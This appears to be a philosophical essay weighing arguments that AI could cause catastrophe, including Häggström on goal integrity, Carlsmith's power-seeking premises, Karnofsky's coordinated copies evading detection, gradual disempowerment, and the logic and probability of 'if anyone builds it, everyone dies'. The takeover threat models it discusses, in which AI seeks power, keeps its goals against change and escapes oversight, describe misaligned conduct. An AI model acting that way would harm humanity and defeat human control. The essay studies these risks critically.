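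Häggström asks us to imagine a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Something prompts it to consider whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It can only judge the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would lead to fewer, so it keeps its original goal. AI safety researchers call this tendency goal integrity. Häggström allows for exceptions. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and promise a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine would then switch, because switching would lead to more paperclips.

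In discussing the thoughts that AlphaGo+++ supposedly cannot have, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from concluding that it is true. Any superintelligence could consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, the claim is false, and a very intelligent machine would reject it for that reason, just as intelligent people reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

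This works only if no moral claim is true independently of anyone's goals. Häggström's "Moral Realism Tall Order" combines three ideas: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them must act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström doubts the package, but admits that if it is true, most of his reasoning about the paperclip machine fails. He also admits that his defence has "a bit of circularity". When a biologist asked him why the machine could not rise above its narrow goal, he answered that a machine that did so would never have been a true paperclip maximizer. That answer assumes that machines can have perfectly stable goals, which is part of what he was trying to show.

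Even if all of these assumptions were true, people might not be safe. Häggström points to a passage in which Bostrom considers whether morality might require turning all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström is right that the argument need not equivocate. Müller and Cannon themselves allow that general intelligence may include instrumental intelligence. If it does, the machine in line 1 has both, and the question is whether its wider abilities would change its goals. A defender who says they wouldn't has to support a disputed claim about minds. Human experience doesn't settle the question. Müller and Cannon point out that people do give up bad goals after thinking about them, but clever people have also put a great deal of thought into cruelty, and reflection has not led humanity to agree on how to live.

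His reply also shows only what is possible. The orthogonality thesis implies that someone could build a superintelligent machine with terrible goals, but leaves open how likely anyone is to do so. That is enough for Häggström because he counts any nonzero chance of disaster as a "risk", although he personally puts the risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that everyone will die, so they also need to show that current methods would produce terrible goals.

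The paperclip story also assumes that the machine judges every option, including changes to itself, by a single fixed standard. A machine with several loosely connected aims, or with habits that nobody would call goals, might drift towards something better or worse when it reflected on them. So "conflicting goals" also stipulates that the goals are stable.

The definition of superintelligence also includes power. Häggström writes that a high enough level of instrumental intelligence is what the machine needs to fill the world with paperclips, because instrumental intelligence is by definition good at achieving goals. On that reading, calling a machine superintelligent already assumes that it can overcome people who try to stop it.

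### Whether capability brings power

The distinction between capability and power is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that to understand what AI will do to the world, we should study power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. According to the commentary *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a diagram in the essay contrasts two views of how people might lose control of AI. On the first, greater capability brings greater power almost automatically, so safety depends on keeping control of the more capable systems. On Narayanan and Kapoor's own view, capability need not bring power, and safety depends largely on institutions and incentives.

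They restated the case in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. If an AI system invents a promising drug, for example, doctors still need time to test it on patients. They also call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

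Comparisons between species offer some support for separating intelligence from power. Bostrom's warning about gorillas, which others give about chimpanzees, assumes that humans owe their power over other species to intelligence. Carlsmith, who shares the worry, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. He adds that a single human without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

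Patel finds the same gap within human society, where he argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Physicists do not run the world, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave. But Patel also notes that having many people like Trevithick helped Britain build an empire. Intelligence may therefore help a group a great deal even when it does little for the members who have it.

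People who think capability does bring power have replied in two ways. Both replies appear in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superhuman. The response first defends the word "intelligence" by arguing that, although nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, and anyone who refused to say so would make bad predictions about both. It also recommends a mock-serious paper that uses the standard objections to superintelligence to prove that no machine could be larger than a human, since size too has many dimensions. This is a good answer to the complaint that intelligence is too vague to compare, but it doesn't address the complaint that intelligence isn't power.

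The second reply is that a company with a superintelligence could use it against the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, for example by "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape". Persuasion, politics and business strategy are all intellectual skills, so a machine that exceeded people in virtually all domains would exceed them in those. It also wouldn't have to win over the most cautious institutions. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and the group expects the boldest of them to set the pace of adoption.

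Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a testable prediction that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI with superhuman mathematical ability might be no better than a good lobbyist at changing a regulator's mind. They also insist that AI should be compared with people who have AI tools themselves. Their opponents object that humans faced no evolutionary pressure to reach the limit of what is possible in forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability has never depended on biology alone. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly.

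The dispute is partly about what to count. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Even the higher number measures only use. Doctors can ignore the advice they ask for, so widespread use alone does not show that anyone has handed over authority.

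Some obstacles to power are harder to overcome than others. Persuasion can't make cells divide faster, so a machine that needed a long biological experiment would have to wait or find a substitute. But many obstacles are people's decisions, and people can change their decisions when someone convinces them, pays them or offers them an advantage over a rival. A defender of the conditional premise therefore has to show which obstacles stand between a capable machine and a catastrophe, and how the machine would overcome each one. Many defenders don't try to show this, and *The Power of Intelligence* observes that people often tacitly assume a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited.

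### Carlsmith's argument from strategic planners

An argument for catastrophe may not need every disputed part of the stipulation. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith tried to make the case without superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. He starts from APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people.

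Carlsmith then makes six claims about the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great harm, on the order of a trillion dollars' worth.
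5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

In April 2021 he gave these claims probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. The 2021 numbers also roughly show how he divided the risk between the two premises of the standard argument. The first two multiply to 52%. The other four multiply to about 10%, which was his estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems became feasible and people had strong reasons to build them.

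His argument does not need a machine that is better than people at nearly everything, a sudden leap in ability or a single system that dominates the world. It turns two of the four parts of the stipulation, conflicting goals and power, into claims with probabilities, so a reader can disagree with one and recalculate. Someone who accepted everything else but gave the fifth claim a probability of 10% would get a total of about 1.3%.

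Carlsmith's definition of APS systems still includes agency and a little power, since it picks them out partly by their skill at tasks that bring power. Patel would say that being the best at research brings a person less power than Carlsmith supposes. The argument also relies on the hypothesis that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Some researchers have tried to prove this as a theorem. The argument further assumes that companies would deploy flawed systems and that people would then fail to correct the problem. Carlsmith is aware that people can steer much of the process that produces AI, an advantage chimpanzees lacked when humans evolved.

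### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues for catastrophic AI risk without assuming superhuman ability. In a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that AI systems become only about as capable as skilled people. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trained the first one could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

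A rough calculation can produce a number of that size. Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to think at human speed. Each copy then uses about 3.15 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so the computation used for training could run roughly 320 million copies for a year. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computation, there would be about 3 million, which is still a large workforce but far short of a rival civilization.

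Karnofsky argues that a population on this scale could do research, earn money, acquire equipment and recruit human allies, and that it could defeat humanity if its members worked together. In that essay he deliberately leaves aside why they would want to. So he still assumes agency and conflicting goals, but he relies on numbers and coordination instead of superhuman capability.

Coordination is more plausible among copies of one program than among strangers. A commenter on Patel's post argued against him that thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue collective goals in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even detect. If power belongs to groups, as Patel says, then a program that can become a group at will could gain power quickly. But identical copies also share weaknesses. Developers who found a dangerous flaw in one copy would know to look for it in the others, and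 could do so before running millions of them.

### Losing control without an enemy

According to Jan Kulveit and colleagues, the argument doesn't need conflicting goals either. Their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how humanity could lose its influence without any machine plotting against it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and films and newspapers need people to make them. As AI systems take over this work, institutions need people less and so have less reason to serve them. Losses in one area make losses in another more likely, since firms that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws that once protected workers. People might keep the right to vote but have little influence through it.

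Political scientists have long made a similar argument about states funded by oil revenue, whose rulers can ignore citizens they do not need to tax. But Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Pensioners also have considerable influence in many countries, although nobody needs their labour. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves, and that an automated economy would have no such bond with the people living in it.

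This argument does not need a hostile agent, but it still makes a strong assumption about capability, that AI systems will become better or cheaper than people at nearly all the work that gives people influence. It also assumes that competition would stop companies and countries from holding back, and that people could not recover their influence once they noticed they were losing it. Patel rejects the picture of one machine that outthinks everyone, but he comes close to making the first half of this argument when he predicts that automated firms will "outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways".

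The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a route to catastrophe that requires even less capability. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, published in 2025, contrasts decisive risks, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, with accumulative ones, in which AI contributes to many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and economic disruption. A society could survive any one of these harms, but together they wear down its ability to recover, until a shock that it would once have withstood causes a collapse.

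Her argument does not have to assume any new sort of machine, since AI already contributes to harms of these kinds. It does have to assume that the harms make one another worse and build up faster than people repair them. The last step may be the hardest to support, because a catastrophe is existential only if there is no recovery, and societies have recovered from world wars, plagues and the collapse of empires.

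### Whether the arguments add up

People starting from such different assumptions all arrive at catastrophe, and how much this strengthens the case for AI risk depends on whether their arguments could fail separately. Suppose someone gives each of three routes to catastrophe a 10% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If all three depend on the same thing going wrong, so that either all of them lead to catastrophe or none does, the chance is still 10%.

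The table sets out what each argument needs.

| Argument | How capable the AI must be | Must AI have harmful goals of its own? | Must people fail to correct the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Better than people at almost every mental task | Yes | Yes |
| Carlsmith | Better than the best people at some tasks that bring power | Yes | Yes |
| Karnofsky | About as capable as skilled people, in vast numbers | Yes | Yes |
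| Kulveit and colleagues | Better or cheaper than people at nearly all work | No | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh | Much as today, in wide use | No | Yes |

The first three arguments would all fail if AI systems reliably had harmless goals. The last two would survive, so they add something. But all five require that people fail to correct the problem. People may fail in different ways, since an engineer who misses a flaw in a machine makes a different mistake from a parliament that lets its voters become irrelevant. Even so, a society with alert regulators and competent institutions would be safer on every row than a careless one, so the true figure for the three imaginary routes would probably lie between 10% and 27%.

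Carlsmith mentions several writers who have suggested that arguments for AI risk have "shifted" or "drifted" over time. He sees some drift but thinks the central idea, that powerful artificial agents with bad objectives might disempower humans, has stayed much the same. Drift would be a problem if people kept the conclusion and looked for new reasons whenever the old ones failed, because the number of reasons would then be weak evidence that the conclusion is true. Someone who once feared a sudden takeover and now fears a gradual one can address this worry by saying how much their estimate of the danger fell when they gave up the first argument, since an estimate that didn't fall at all was probably never based on that argument.

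The arguments also have different conclusions. Kulveit and colleagues may give us good reason to fear that people will lose their influence over firms and governments. That adds to the total danger from AI, but it neither strengthens nor weakens the case that a superintelligent agent would kill everyone.

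## What is a conditional worth when its "if" is uncertain?

Nobody knows whether people will ever build a superintelligent agent, or even the more modest systems that Carlsmith and Karnofsky describe. Readers therefore have to judge the sentence "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" without knowing whether anyone will build it. This is hard because logicians have disagreed since ancient Greece about what "if" means, and the sentence has very different chances of being true under three of their readings.

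### The "if" of the logic textbooks

Philo of Megara held that "if A, then C" is false when A is true and C is false, and true in every other case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces the same rule through Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell into modern logic, where it defines the material conditional. Under this rule, "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is false only if someone builds a superintelligence and people survive. If nobody ever builds one, the sentence is true, and so is "if anyone builds it, everyone lives for ever".

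Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone builds a superintelligence, and a 30% chance that everyone dies if they do. Read as a material conditional, "If someone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies" is false only if someone builds one and people survive. The probability of that is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the conditional is 86% likely to be true. If we lower the chance of building a superintelligence to 1% and keep the 30% fixed, the conditional becomes 99.3% likely to be true. Floridi finds superintelligence utterly implausible, so on this reading he would have to be almost certain both that everyone dies if someone builds one and that everyone becomes immortal if someone builds one.

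Dorothy Edgington makes this complaint in general terms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001). Someone may think that the Republicans will lose an election and also reject the claim that if they win, they will double income tax. On the material reading these opinions conflict, because a Republican defeat would make that claim true. Edgington thinks it is sensible to hold both. People who reasoned only with the material conditional could not tell believable warnings from unbelievable ones whenever the danger was unlikely to arise.

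The philosopher Paul Grice defended the material reading by distinguishing what is true from what is helpful to say. In David Lewis's example, someone points at some harmless mushrooms and says "you won't eat those and live". The listener leaves them alone, so the remark is true but badly misleading. Edgington replies that the problem affects what people believe as well as what they say. I can be sure that you won't eat the mushrooms and still reject "if you eat them, you will die".

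The problem also affects the premises of a conditional proof. "Any superintelligent agent built with current methods has hostile goals" is true as a material conditional if nobody ever builds such an agent, so a defender has to mean something stronger.

### Supposing that someone builds it

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, suggested a better test in a passage published in 1931. He wrote that when two people argue about "if *p*, then *q*" and neither knows whether *p* is true, they are "adding *p* hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and then arguing about *q*. To apply the test to superintelligence, we suppose someone has built one, adjust our other beliefs to fit, and ask how likely catastrophe seems.

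Ernest Adams turned this into a formula in the 1960s. According to Adams's thesis, the probability of "if A, then C" is the conditional probability of C given A:

P(C | A) = P(A and C) / P(A)

In the example above, the chance that someone builds the machine and everyone dies is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Dividing by 0.2 gives back 30%, not 86%. Making the machine less likely no longer makes the warning more credible, because P(A) cancels out in the division. The statistician Bruno de Finetti compared such a conditional to a bet that a card will be a king if it is a club. If the card is a heart, the bet is off. On this view, a person who bets that catastrophe will follow if someone builds a superintelligence by 2100 gets the stake back if nobody builds one by then.

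Adams's thesis has critics. Sikorski (2022), in *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals*, argues that experiments on how people use "if" do not support it well. There is also a mathematical difficulty, which David Lewis discovered. Suppose that "if A, then C" is an ordinary statement, written A → C, whose probability always equals P(C | A), even after we learn something new. If we learned that C was true, the probability of C given A would become 1. If we learned that C was false, it would become 0. So:

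P(A → C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C)

The chance of catastrophe given a superintelligence would then always equal the chance of catastrophe overall, which is absurd. *Tenable conditionals* quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who called the idea behind this equation "the most comprehensibly refuted thesis in philosophy". Adams avoided this result by denying that a conditional is an ordinary statement with a probability of being true. On his view, someone who says "if A, then C" expresses how likely they think C is, supposing A. AI forecasters lose nothing by accepting this, since they can report that probability whatever "if" turns out to mean.

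### The nearest worlds in which someone builds it

Someone warns you that if you touch a wire you will get a shock, and you leave it alone. Whether the warning was right seems to depend on whether the wire was live. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis built on this idea to develop a theory of counterfactuals, which are conditionals of the form "if A had happened, C would have happened." The theory uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. Roughly, a counterfactual is true when C happens in the worlds most like ours in which A happens. In the worlds most like ours in which you touch the wire, the wiring is as it actually is, so you get a shock if it is live.

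Two sentences about President Kennedy's assassination show that this reading can differ from Ramsey's. We know somebody shot Kennedy, so we accept "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did". But we can reject "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", because it implies a second assassin was waiting.

We can make up a similar pair about AI. Suppose governments strictly enforce a ban on superintelligence, with an exception only for designs that pass an extremely demanding safety test. Someone living under the ban could reasonably think that if a superintelligence now exists, it is probably safe, because the ban would have stopped an unsafe one. They could also think that if a company had built a superintelligence before the ban, that superintelligence would have killed everyone.

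Supporters of a ban need the second of these thoughts. If the ban succeeds and nobody builds the machine, de Finetti's bet is off and the material conditional is trivially true. The ban will have been worthwhile only if things would have gone badly without it. Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence about the future, like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", counts as a counterfactual. Edgington counts it as an ordinary indicative, but she notes how easily an indicative turns into a counterfactual. Someone who says "if you go in, you will get hurt" can say, after the roof has fallen in, "if you had gone in, you would have got hurt".

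It is also difficult to decide which worlds are nearest. Kment points out in *Counterfactuals and Explanation* that we have to weigh different kinds of similarity against one another, and he disagrees with Lewis about the weights. For example, it is unclear whether a world where one company makes a surprise breakthrough next year is more like ours than a world where many countries build superintelligence together in 2090. If one person pictures the first world and expects a catastrophe, and another pictures the second and doesn't, they may not notice that they are discussing different events.

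Yudkowsky and Soares reduce this problem by limiting their thesis to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". The limit matters because a true conditional can become false when a detail is added to its antecedent. This match will light if I strike it, but it does not follow that it will light if I strike it under water. Similarly, someone can accept that a superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone but deny that one built after a century of research on safe goals would.

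Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 90% if people build superintelligence with current techniques and 10% if they use much better ones. If there is a 25% chance that they use current techniques, the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%. If there is a 75% chance that they do, it is 70%. Two people who agree about what each method would lead to can therefore differ by 40 percentage points about the simpler conditional in the book's title. Evidence that superintelligence will come soon would move them towards the higher number, because it would leave less time for methods to change.

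### Putting the premises into one sum

To get from a conditional to the overall chance of catastrophe, we add up the ways in which catastrophe could happen:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not-A) × P(C | not-A)

Here A means that someone builds a superintelligent agent and C means that AI causes a catastrophe. The last term covers catastrophes that AI might cause without any superintelligence, for instance by the gradual routes that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly divides existential risk into outcomes that follow a sudden civilization-scale catastrophe and outcomes that do not, such as gradual disempowerment.

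Suppose P(A) is 0.2, P(C | A) is 0.3 and P(C | not-A) is 0.01. Then P(C) is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.068, or 6.8%. The table shows the result of changing one of these numbers at a time.

| What changes | P(A) | P(C given A) | P(C given not-A) | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 6.8% |
| Superintelligence is less likely | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 2.5% |
| Superintelligence is more likely | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 24.2% |
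| Superintelligence is safer | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.4% |
| Superintelligence is more dangerous | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 18.8% |
| Weaker AI is harmless | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 6.0% |
| Weaker AI is more dangerous | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 14.0% |

At the starting point, raising the danger from weaker AI by ten percentage points adds eight points to the total, because there is an 80% chance that weaker AI is all anyone will build. Raising the danger from superintelligence by ten points adds only two. So people who think superintelligence is unlikely should care much more about whether Kulveit and Kasirzadeh are right than about whether a superintelligence would be hostile. If P(A) rises to 0.8, the increase for superintelligence adds eight points and the increase for weaker AI adds two, so the dispute about the conditional premise becomes the most important one. P(A) makes no difference to the total if a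 superintelligence would be exactly as dangerous as the AI people would otherwise have.

Experts often disagree about the machine's nature. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises a study by Field that found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Their disagreement is largely about P(C | A).

The numbers in the sum can affect one another, which is easy to overlook. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, imagines that an alarming accident leads governments to stop funding AI research. Progress slows, but an AI system still eventually improves itself until it is very powerful, and by then the methods for controlling AI are out of date. If such a policy halved P(A) from 0.2 to 0.1, it would lower the overall risk unless it also raised P(C | A) from 0.3 to more than 0.59. A supporter of a ban can accept Grossi's warning but doubt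 that the effect would be that large.

### The estimates in "AI Survival Stories"

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne base their calculation on four survival stories: a technical plateau, a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. They call this a "Swiss cheese" model, after a way of describing accidents in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and disaster happens only if there is a path through every slice.

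Cappelen and colleagues give a reason to doubt each safeguard. They doubt a technical plateau because money and talent are going into AI and because AI may improve AI. A cultural plateau would require the whole world to agree on a ban, though every country would gain by breaking it. Alignment is difficult because AI systems may compete with people for scarce resources, and because people plan to control those systems. Oversight depends on people and switches that can fail, and it has to keep working for thousands of years.

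The last requirement strongly affects their estimates. If oversight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing disastrously in any year, and each year were independent, the chance of at least one disaster in 3,000 years would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. AI might help people make oversight safer over time, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods when danger grows faster than safety. They are probably right that nothing stays perfectly safe for so long. But they acknowledge in their replies to critics that nuclear-armed states also look very dangerous by this standard. A voter who wants to know about the next fifty years should expect a lower figure.

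The moderate optimist in *AI Survival Stories*, who gives each of the four stories a 50% chance, puts the risk of destruction at 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that it is hard to get below 5% without a lot of confidence somewhere. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the overall risk under 5%, they must be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight will then work. But modest uncertainty about each story leads to a wide range of answers. Someone who gives each one between a 5% and a 25% chance gets an overall risk between 32% and 81%.

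Grossi accepts the formula but thinks 6.25% is too low for someone who has no idea how likely each story is. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, so if alignment fails, about half the possible methods of oversight fail with it. He therefore cuts oversight's chance from 50% to 25%, which raises the total to 9.4%. Linking oversight to a ban as well raises the total to 10.4%. The correction applies only to people who chose 50% without considering these links. The method already requires estimating oversight's chance on the assumption that alignment has failed, so a careful estimator would have allowed for the lost methods of oversight.

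His other objection is that there may be survival stories nobody has thought of. One unknown story with an even chance of success would halve 6.25% to about 3.1%. Four of them would reduce it to 0.39%. Since we can't know how many there are, Grossi concludes that we can't give a firm number, or even a range.

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, is more hopeful in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. He agrees that a list of survival stories can leave some out, such as one in which many powerful AI systems, none of them safe alone, stop one another from taking over. Omissions make the estimated probability of catastrophe too high, so the list gives an upper bound. An argument like Carlsmith's covers only one route to destruction, so it gives a lower bound. Dung suggests using both.

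Comparing the two bounds can also reveal mistakes. Carlsmith's revised estimate of catastrophe by 2070 was more than 10%. The probability over thousands of years must be at least as high, so nobody can consistently accept that estimate and an upper bound of 6.25% on the same outcome over the longer period. Some of the gap might come from definitions, since Cappelen and colleagues do not count a future in which AI rules politically but leaves people free in their personal lives. If the definitions match, at least one of the numbers has to change.

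Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but they think it is close to the true figure. They compare it to working out whether a friend will come to a party by listing illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. Something else could keep the friend away, but it rarely does. This comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why guests miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilization go through the arrival of superintelligence.

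### Whether governments should use such numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They consider how a forecaster might justify such an estimate to a sceptic. An insurer can point to thousands of similar drivers, but no past event is much like human extinction caused by AI. Scientists can use physics and records of thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones happen, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" because forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on.

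Estimates of the risk vary. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%.

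A good record on ordinary questions would not settle which forecasters are right about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet under a common scoring rule, reliably showing that the first was better would take roughly a hundred million forecasts. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk run high, because people who fear AI are more likely to take up the subject. They hold that a democratic government owes people a justification before it limits their freedom, and that a forecaster's hunch can't provide one.

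Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting website Metaculus but wrote in a personal capacity, replied with a defence of forecasting in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She thinks probabilities can still help with policy on rare events when people use them alongside scenarios and other tools. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives an example of how numbers can help people who disagree. Oil companies, environmental groups and fishermen in California had argued for decades over what to do with old offshore oil platforms. Once they had a model that set out each assumption, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan. But facts about platforms and fish are much easier to check than facts about superintelligence, so a model of AI risk may show people where they disagree without bringing them closer to agreement.

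A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out in the comments that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, partly because restrictions are "likely to increase" existential risk. Like forecasts of AI catastrophe, that claim is about an unprecedented event and has no reference class. They do recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why governments shouldn't also make sure their policies would be adequate if the risk were high.

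Another reader noticed that a forecaster's overall probability of doom mixes the danger with everyone's expected response to it. A minister deciding whether to act needs to know how much acting would change the risk. The chance that an asteroid destroys humanity might be close to zero because people would deflect it, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. With AI, it is hard even to define "doing nothing", since companies work on making their systems reliable in order to sell them.

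Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should justify a law solely by citing a "10%" risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which takes existential risk seriously, also says there is no standard method for calculating that probability. But doing nothing is also a gamble, and a government doesn't make it safer by refusing to estimate the risk.

### Uses that need no firm probability

A conditional can guide research even if nobody can reliably estimate the probability of its antecedent. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would be catastrophic because people could not detect its plans has a reason to study detection now. If that work would take twenty years, waiting until a superintelligence was certain to arrive could leave too little time to finish it.

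Conditionals can also show which premise is most worth testing. Suppose someone puts P(C | A) at 30% because they think safe goals are equally likely to be easy to build in, which would make P(C | A) nearly zero, or hard, which would make it 60%. With the other numbers from the table, the overall risk is either about 0.8% or about 12.8%. Finding out whether safe goals are easy to build in would help them far more than slightly improving their estimate of P(A). Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that averages mislead when conditional probabilities are uncertain by factors of ten or a hundred. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%.

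Cappelen and colleagues show that different hopes call for different plans. Anyone relying on a technical plateau can concentrate on AI's ordinary harms. Those relying on oversight should fund tools that detect and disable dangerous systems. Those relying on a ban should be ready to press for one after an accident, while memories are fresh. These plans can conflict. In one scenario, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody demands a ban, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues suggest making good use of accidents that occur, not causing them or letting them happen.

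A company or government can also commit in advance to act if it observes a certain capability. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without help until specified safeguards are in place. The developer can make this promise without knowing how likely such a model is. If the capability never appears, the promise will have required little more than preparation and testing. Sceptics and worriers can agree to the same rule even if they disagree about whether it will ever apply.

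Commitments of this kind help with a problem that the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raised about gradual risks. If each year of AI development adds only a little danger, no one has an obvious reason to stop in any particular year. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the accumulated risk must still cross the level people consider acceptable at some point, even if it is hard to tell when. They add that each year of development makes AI harder to remove from the economy. A threshold chosen beforehand gives people a definite time to act, before they become too dependent on AI to do so.

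The difficulty is choosing the threshold. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes rules that require particular safeguards for particular capabilities, but doubts whether anyone can specify the right thresholds in advance or show that keeping to them makes the risk acceptable. A tester may miss a capability, and a company that has promised to stop may change its mind when a rival keeps going. A threshold also has to come well before the danger, because a promise to act once a superintelligent agent exists would be useless if the conditional premise is true.

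### Pascal's mugging

Some people try to do without a good estimate of P(A) by arguing that the stakes are so high that any chance at all justifies concern. The philosopher Rebecca Roache has defended giving weight to unlikely outcomes when their expected harm is high. Most homeowners similarly insure their houses, even though few houses burn down. The expected harm of an outcome is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be, so a 1% chance of killing eight billion people has an expected harm of 80 million deaths.

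This reasoning goes wrong when the probabilities become tiny and the stakes have no limit. In a puzzle that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magical powers to kill people in another universe. You think there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that he is telling the truth. He replies that he will kill 10¹⁸ people, so the expected number of deaths if you refuse is a thousand. If you lower your estimate, he can raise the number.

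Almost everyone agrees that you should keep your wallet, but people disagree about why. One answer is that you have no better reason to believe the stranger than to believe the opposite, that he will kill the same people if you pay, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another is that his claim becomes less believable in proportion to the number of lives he says he controls. Some philosophers limit how much any outcome's badness can count, while others ignore probabilities below some very small level. Every rule has a drawback. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities, for example, has to decide what counts as tiny, and may ignore a thousand separate dangers that together are worth worrying about.

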